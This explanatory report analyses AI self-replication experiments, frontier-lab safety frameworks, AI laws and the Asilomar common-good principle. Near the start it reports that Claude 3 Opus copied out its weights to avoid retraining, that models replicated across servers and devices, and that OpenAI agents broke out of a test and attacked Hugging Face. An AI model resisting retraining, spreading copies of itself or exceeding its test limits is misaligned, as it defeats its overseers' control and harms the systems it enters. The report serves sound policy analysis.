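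In a separate run, Air and colleagues gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the third made a fourth in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. Each copy had only one target, so the number of copies grew by one at each step rather than doubling.

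Whether a population of copies grows depends on each copy's success rate and how many attempts it gets before somebody removes it. With a success rate of 33%, a copy that gets four attempts produces 1.3 successors on average, which is enough for growth. With a success rate of 6%, it would need 17 attempts to average more than one successor. An unreliable system could therefore still spread if failed attempts used few resources and nobody noticed them.

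Real computers would be harder targets. Air and colleagues' servers each had a single, easily exploited weakness and no additional defences, and the agents knew where to find them. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough processors. Jamieson O'Reilly, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would attract attention.

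Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. O'Reilly's argument is convincing for an ordinary office network but weaker for the specialised servers that could run these models. The owners of those servers might well notice someone else using such expensive processors, though.

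### Smaller models and household devices

The need for powerful servers would matter less if small models could replicate. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Anthropic published in October 2026. In one, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly.

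The other experiment used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Researchers put an AI worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not complete the sequence. Anthropic estimated from past progress that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that the number of infected devices would then double every few days.

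The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the AI programs to spread, that the researchers' own software had launched them, and that the target machines required no login. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* likewise reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps. These are good reasons not to treat the result as showing what would happen on real devices. The model that ran on the TV boxes was also small, and none of the small models completed the spread, so the two experiments did not show that a model able to run on such boxes could also spread. Anthropic's date is its forecast for when one will.

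In one experiment, when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Self-replication could therefore increase quality as well as quantity, because later copies can use what earlier copies learned without anyone retraining the model.

### Whether systems try to replicate

In all of these tests, people told the models to copy themselves or to spread. A capable system might never attempt it unprompted, and the UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by December 2025. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers. They also cite a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that its developers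 would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

Researchers had arranged these circumstances, so the percentages do not measure how often a model would try to copy itself in ordinary use. Still, the results show that a system can try even though nobody designed it to. Air and colleagues expect the tendency to become more common as companies train models to pursue goals that take longer to reach, because an agent that keeps running has more time to finish its task.

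## Strict safety and control measures: what companies and governments have adopted

Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" and Principle 21 for planning, but the drafters did not describe what would count as either. Companies and governments have since written their own rules, and four tests help show how strict those rules are: whether the rule specifies in advance what triggers it, whether someone other than the developer can check that the trigger has been met, whether the rule sets a definite consequence, and whether the people responsible carry out that consequence when the rule is triggered.

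Suppose a dam operator promises to open the gates when the water reaches a red line on the wall. The line is fixed, the villagers downstream can see it, and they know what should happen when the water reaches it. After one wet winter, they also know whether the operator keeps promises. They could not check a promise to "respond appropriately to high water". However, the four tests show only how firmly a rule binds, not whether it goes far enough, so an operator who promised to open the gates by one centimetre could pass them all and still flood the village.

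### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Such a framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

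The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July 2026 sets out two ways the company can meet its threshold for automated research. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double their earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

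Doubling the rate of progress squares the gain made in a year, because gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain. A year at double that rate would bring two years' worth of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has reworded this threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024. In March 2025 it created two levels. The lower level was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model reached that level, the company had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later the company abolished the lower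 level and the requirement to make an affirmative case. It kept publishing risk reports on its models, which may contain some of the same analysis.

The two later changes were narrower. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubled progress, not doubled researcher productivity. The July change addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its old speed because new computers were arriving more slowly, but AI doubled it, bringing it back to its old speed. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown and AI's contribution might keep cancelling out and the runaway growth it was worried about might never start.

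That reasoning is sensible, and a company should fix an ambiguity it discovers. But a trigger is only loosely fixed in advance if the company can rewrite it as its models approach it. The July wording took effect one week before the date at which Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

If Anthropic meets the threshold, it promises to take specific steps, none of which requires it to slow down. It would complete ambitious research projects on security and log all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats from employees or the models themselves. It would also test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards, and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

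The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team or malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment.

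Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

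The collective action problem alone does not establish that a pause by Anthropic would do harm overall. Suppose Anthropic's work adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' work adds 3. If Anthropic stops, the total falls from 4 points to 3, unless its absence makes the rivals more dangerous. The pause would do harm overall only if the rivals' share rose by more than 1 point, perhaps because nobody was left to pressure them into matching better safeguards. This could happen, but it is less likely for a pause of several weeks than for one of several years.

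The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They still regard the loss of the pledge as serious, because breaking it publicly would have attracted scrutiny, and possibly the attention of regulators. A report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect.

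On balance, though, they prefer the change to keeping a promise that Anthropic would not honour. They also argue that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Harsher consequences make a rule stricter on paper but give the developer more reason to deny that the rule applies, unless somebody else makes that judgement.

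Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This delay lasts only as long as the lead does. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Judging whether either situation applies requires knowledge of other companies' unreleased work, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. In April, it clarified that it also remains free to pause for any other reason.

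### A threshold met by expectation

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its own progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the unredacted version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of that date was low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

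METR's broader study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, reached a similar figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records that METR's Ajeya Cotra, on reading the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A threshold of two lies inside the confidence interval, so even evaluators with good access could not determine by measurement whether Anthropic had crossed it.

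Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the American securities regulator had to describe the risks to investors. On 2 November it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had met it. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the performance of its current models. The wording of the policy permits this. Forecasting also lets a company act earlier than it could if it waited for benchmarks, which show that research has accelerated only after the research is finished.

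A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, however. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models, the expected acceleration or its date. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, some secrecy is itself a safety measure, but it means that only a few invited experts can check Anthropic's claims under the policy, while the public has to rely on METR's summary.

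The determination also exposed a gap in the policy. The day before, Anthropic had tentatively concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The company can therefore meet the threshold without having any model that does. But the promises to delay development and the strictest rule on external review apply to "highly capable" models, so it is unclear whether they take effect when the company meets the threshold based on expectation.

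Anthropic had finished one of the promised tasks early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the work to improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with outsiders who had competed for rewards. On the rest, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in the November filing. The episode gives some support to the argument about perverse incentives, since a company facing a compulsory pause would have been much less willing to announce, based on a forecast, that it had crossed the line. But it also shows the drawback of encouraging honesty this way, which is that the announcement required so little of the company.

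### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has one threshold for accelerating AI research and another for automating it.

| Threshold | What sets it off | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and no deployment until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
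| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
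| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable total cost | The same review, with a higher level of security |

OpenAI's Critical threshold has the most severe consequence in the table, a definite instruction to "halt". Its trigger is much higher than Anthropic's, a fivefold increase in speed instead of a doubling, although the two companies measure different things. It may also come too late, because three months of progress at five times the 2024 speed would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 speed, all before the rule applied. The alternative trigger, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner, but only if people agreed on what that means.

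*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, argues that OpenAI never defines that term or the safeguards of a Critical standard. The halt ends once OpenAI has specified such safeguards, so the company decides both when it starts and when it ends. The critique also found that self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. OpenAI had used two outside organisations for biological risks and three for cyberattacks.

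Google DeepMind's triggers are at least as loose, because the company has to decide how much acceleration counts as substantial. One clear strength of its rule is the review before large-scale internal use, since a system that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, where a rule about public release would not apply.

All three companies' policies account for the possibility that competitors will be less careful. OpenAI changed its policy to do so in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but might now release one it considered a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model. Google DeepMind has warned that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt them. Anthropic's reasoning in February 2026 therefore departed less from industry practice than the reaction to it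 suggested.

OpenAI's framework has been seriously tested by cyberattacks rather than self-improvement. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) found experts divided over whether they had crossed the Critical line. One thought the line might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited this and the July attack as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The company held back part of its training before formally deciding that the model was Critical. The threshold did influence what OpenAI did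 in this case, but when it released the model in September, outsiders had to take its word that the new safeguards were sufficient.

### Self-replication and the Beijing red line

Principle 22 treats self-replication as seriously as self-improvement, but the company frameworks no longer do. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and reaching it would have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that required only further testing and preparation, because it no longer thought these abilities justified the stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for systems that acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented computers. The next version dropped this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI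 risks* (2025) lists self-replication among the new "research" categories in OpenAI's framework, which are subjects to study without thresholds that restrict a release.

There is a case for these changes, since a weak model that can copy itself is more of a nuisance than a catastrophe. But the companies made them before models became much better at copying themselves in Palisade Research's tests.

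The clearest rule on the subject comes from a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on several red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This fixes the main weakness of Principle 22, which applies only to systems designed to do these things. A network-management system that unexpectedly learned to copy itself would violate the Beijing rule but might fall outside Principle 22.

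The trigger is therefore fairly clear, and any competent laboratory can test whether an open-weight model meets it. The Beijing statement is weaker on consequences. Its signatories called on governments to require registration of powerful systems and on developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, but they could not compel either. They also did not specify what should happen to a system that had already crossed one. The statement gave nobody a duty to act when Palisade's agent copied itself from country to country.

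### What the law adds

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in resolutions in 2018 and 2023, but neither resolution imposes a duty on anyone. SB 53, a state law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

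SB 53 makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable, but each company still chooses what to promise. The law sets no threshold for self-improvement and does not require anyone to pause. Its penalties are also small. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the requirements of California and the European Union, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents may let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the one a regulator would enforce. Nathan Calvin,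 whose complaints about Anthropic appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company's compliance document has no binding provisions on the internal use of models, which is where recursive self-improvement would take place.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which was the part of the bill closest to a strict consequence.

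The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the subject of Principle 22. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible sources of "systemic risk". Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate and reduce such risks, whether or not the model was designed to replicate. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to define levels of risk in measurable terms, to use independent evaluators in most cases, and not to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

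On paper, the Act and its code meet the tests of outside checking and stated consequences better than any company framework. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The trigger is weaker, because each developer proposes its own risk levels and its own standard of acceptable risk. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it will enforce the consequences.

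A federal law could displace American state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, depending on its wording. A draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, and Mowshowitz judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have overridden.

### The argument over a slower pace

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported over the following months that models had taken unplanned or forbidden actions during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, and employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

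*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that risk prevention needed time to catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

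Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Anthropic's argument about companies can be applied to countries to support his position. If a country that slows down only lets a less careful one take the lead, the world may end up no safer, and it will have to wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Like Anthropic's argument, this one depends on how the rival would behave. It is weaker if the rival would also agree to slow down, which nobody can find out without asking.

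Mark Zuckerberg of Meta raised a different objection in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and citing Meta's own delay of a model. On this view, each company can stop when it finds a problem. This works well for faults that testing reveals before a release, but less well for the attack on Hugging Face, in which the testing itself did the damage. Still, his example and the other pauses of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of the collective action argument. Several companies delayed work by weeks without waiting for their competitors, and none of them lost its place among the leading developers as a result.

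At the end of September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could be an improvement for companies that have never let an outsider examine their work. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor found that a company had broken a promise, the company would face no legal penalty under the accord.

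### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The measure closest to Principle 22's requirement came two months later, again from a single company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and some steps Anthropic would take on its own. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

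A fixed wait has little effect while each generation of models takes months to build, but it matters more as that time shrinks. If each new model helps build the next, the wait limits development to at most one generation per waiting period, even if AI could design and train its successor instantly. The table shows this limit for the periods that Amodei mentioned.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Total wait over six generations |
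|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Häggström thinks the driver ought to stop. He once thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but now puts the figure at 85. If a runaway process needed six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the 14-day rule would add less than three months, as the table shows. The rule also lets Anthropic continue its research during the wait with older models, which may be almost as good.

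The wait meets the four tests better than most earlier measures. It is triggered by an event that the company can date, although somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier, and it places a definite restriction on recursive self-improvement. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's safety practices, so it might be able to check whether the company complies. Häggström's complaint is about the length of the wait, which the tests do not cover. A 90-day version would be as strict in form and would restrain the process for more than six times as long.

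Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not present it as required by the company's policy, whose conditions for a mandatory delay are much narrower. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In its share documents, Anthropic said that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of that work.

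## Common Good: superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity

A company could follow strict safety rules, keep its superintelligence under perfect control, and then use it to rule everyone else. Principle 23 addresses this danger by restricting the purposes for which anyone may build a superintelligence.

### What the drafters took from Bostrom

Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing how rival AI projects might cooperate. He feared that they would neglect safety to finish first. He thought it was too early to organise a joint project, because few people considered the subject important, but that its purpose could already be stated. According to *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and that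 it should serve widely shared moral ideals.

The Asilomar principle keeps both conditions, reverses their order and adds the phrase "rather than one state or organization". Strictly speaking, the addition is redundant, since a system that benefits only one state does not benefit all humanity. But a government that kept superintelligence for itself might argue that foreigners benefit too, because they can buy cheaper goods. The added words suggest that this would not be enough. They still allow a single state or company to build superintelligence, as long as it does so for everyone's benefit.

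Bostrom's book also contained a more practical idea that the drafters left out, which was that a company could promise in advance to share any profits above some enormous level with the whole world. The promise would be easy to make while such profits were a remote possibility. According to an Oxford submission to REF, the British assessment of university research, the 2020 report *The Windfall Clause* developed one of the book's economic ideas in this way.

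### Shared ideals, shared benefits and the word "only"

A superintelligence could meet either of the two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose a company's system cures most diseases and gives every person on Earth a comfortable income, but also monitors all conversation and silences anyone who criticises the company. It arguably benefits all humanity, but it violates ideals of liberty that people in many countries share. Now suppose a democratic government builds a system that is honest, respects people's rights and cares for the sick, but only within its own borders. This system serves the widely shared ideal that a government should look after its own citizens first, but most of humanity gets nothing from it.

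The word "only" could restrict the purposes for which superintelligence is developed, or it could forbid development until both conditions hold. A rule that surgeons should operate only for the patient's benefit is of the first kind. It forbids operating just to earn a fee but allows an operation with an uncertain outcome. A rule that pilots should take off only with enough fuel is of the second kind, because it keeps the aircraft on the ground until somebody has checked the tank.

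Principle 23 sets two conditions, that superintelligence serve widely shared ethical ideals and that it benefit all humanity, and both seem to describe the purpose of development. On that reading, a developer with the right aims may start work today. If developers instead had to show beforehand that the conditions would be met, development would be forbidden for now, because nobody has shown that a superintelligence would follow shared ideals or established a way to distribute its benefits. Even the first reading requires more than good intentions, since a surgeon who had never studied an operation could hardly claim to be performing it for the patient's benefit.

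### Joshua Greene's argument for agreeing early

Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgement, gave the best case for stating such a principle before anybody could build superintelligence. In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), he argued that AI should not belong to whoever gets the patent or happens to be in power when it arrives, and compared it with clean air and basic healthcare. His argument has three premises:

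1. Fair rules are the ones people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be.
2. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would get superintelligence first, so people could still choose rules for it in roughly that position.
3. Norms and expectations that people establish early can restrain the winner later.

The first premise comes from the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, who called this ignorance a "veil". They disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. Suppose one plan gives nine people in ten a well-being of 100 and the tenth person 0, while another gives everybody 70. Harsanyi would choose the first plan because its average is higher, at 90, while Rawls would choose the second because its worst-off person does better. The words "all humanity" fit Rawls's choice more easily, so Greene's argument supports Principle 23 most clearly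 for people who care about the worst outcome as well as the average.

The second premise is why timing matters. If five companies had an equal chance of winning a $1 trillion prize, most would probably accept an agreement that guaranteed each of them $200 billion, because it has the same expected value as the gamble and no risk. Once one company had a 90% chance, its expected prize would be $900 billion, and it would have a strong reason to refuse.

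However, the participants at Asilomar knew more about their own positions than Greene's comparison to the veil of ignorance suggests. Rawls's imaginary negotiators do not know their own class, wealth or talents, but the participants knew theirs. Although they could not tell which laboratory would win, they knew it was more likely to be in California than in Malawi. Blue and Hogan object that the conference claimed to speak about benefits for all humanity from the perspective of an economically privileged and mostly white group. They note that leading critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, neither attended nor signed.

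Blue and Hogan also draw on the history of the first Asilomar meeting. In 2000 many of its organisers returned for an anniversary workshop and concluded that the original format no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, later warned that it would be "simply too late" for this approach once scientists from corporations dominated a field. Company researchers already played a large part in AI by 2017.

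This is a strong criticism of how the drafters reached Principle 23, but a weaker one of what they wrote. The rule is hardly self-serving, since it means the people most likely to build superintelligence should not keep it for themselves. Its weakness is that the rest of humanity is promised a benefit but given no say in what counts as one. Some people, such as a farmer in Malawi, might prefer a vote on whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

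### Whose ideals?

Susan Schneider and Patrick Lin doubted that humanity has enough shared ideals for the principle to work. Schneider told Conn that "if you add too much content you're never going to get shared ideals", because values differ between cultures and religions. A minimal rule, such as not harming humans, might win general agreement, but she pointed out that harm is sometimes justified or unavoidable. People who accept the rule can therefore still disagree about how to apply it. A utilitarian might sacrifice one person to save many, while a follower of Kant would refuse without that person's consent. Schneider also doubted that competing businesses would build the same ideals into their systems.

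Lin called Principle 23 perhaps the most ambitious of the Asilomar principles. He told Conn that without a common set of values, somebody has to decide whose ethics to follow, and everyone will recommend their own. He thought norms were much better than nothing because they might postpone a disaster, but he expected "a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

One reply is that people can agree on what to forbid without agreeing on why. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point to international human rights law, including the general consensus that no state may practise slavery, torture or genocide. A system that refused to help with any of these would respect at least some widely shared ideals. But countries agree less about other rights. Nearly every country has ratified the two main human rights covenants, yet the two countries most likely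 to build superintelligence have each ratified only one. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

Another reply is to handle disagreement about values fairly rather than require agreement. Bostrom and colleagues mention a "moral parliament", in which each moral view gets influence in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. They also look for policies that people with very different politics would have reason to support if superintelligence were coming, whatever they think of those policies today. Three of these policies concern who gets what.

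Under the first, universal benefit, everyone exposed to the risk should receive some share of the gains. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill her, fairness requires that she also benefit if it goes well. Her share is compensation for a risk she never agreed to run, which gives "all humanity" a firmer basis than generosity. Such compensation could be very expensive. If people would demand $20,000 each (an invented figure) to accept an extra 1% chance of death, compensating 8 billion of them would take $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

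Bostrom and colleagues call another criterion "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. In a world of vast wealth, it matters most that whoever controls the wealth gives away at least a little. They calculate that 5% of world output could provide everybody with $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. This growth would take about six doublings, or roughly two centuries at the pace of the past hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that with human-level machine intelligence the economy might double every year or even every month.

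Great wealth can settle disputes in which the only objection to a project is its cost. A rich enough world can both protect forests and build cathedrals. But wealth can't settle whether people should be free to insult a religion, because each side would object to the other getting its way even if it cost nothing. Schneider's objection therefore still applies to some of the disputes that matter most, though to fewer than it first appears to.

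The remaining criterion, continuity, opposes unnecessarily large shifts in wealth and power. It supports the added words "one state or organization", since whoever developed superintelligence first could help everybody materially and still end up controlling them. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be sure of running their own lives than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running nobody's. They also count the interests of digital minds that might be able to suffer, whereas Principle 23 mentions only humanity.

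### OpenAI's promise to humanity

Greene's third premise is a prediction, and OpenAI is its best test. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to benefit humanity as a whole, so it did not get the idea from Asilomar. But its charter of April 2018 is close in spirit to Principle 23. In it, OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and said its main duty was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI judges whether a rival qualifies, so it can easily avoid acting on this last promise, and in late 2026 it was still competing hard.

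In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise money, but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 the company proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after objections from former employees and others and discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

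OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board of the profit-making company, but it owns only about 26% of the shares, and investors' returns are no longer capped. The table compares the two arrangements in a simplified case where investors put in $10 billion, all subject to a 100-fold cap under the old arrangement. It leaves out the lower caps on later investors and the foundation's right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

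| Total value the company produces | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes a very successful but otherwise ordinary company, and much worse if it becomes the richest organisation in history. Principle 23 is about the second case, which is also the case OpenAI designed the cap for. As Greene had feared, OpenAI weakened its promise to share in that case as it was becoming easier to imagine.

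But his premise did not fail completely. The non-profit kept control, and the attorneys general obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general could intervene because OpenAI had written its purpose into the legal documents of a charity; they could not have enforced a norm that companies had only signed at a conference.

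### How companies say they serve everyone

Superintelligence was a topic for a panel discussion in 2017, but by 2025 several companies were trying to build it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta and Microsoft set up superintelligence teams the following year. Sam Altman described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

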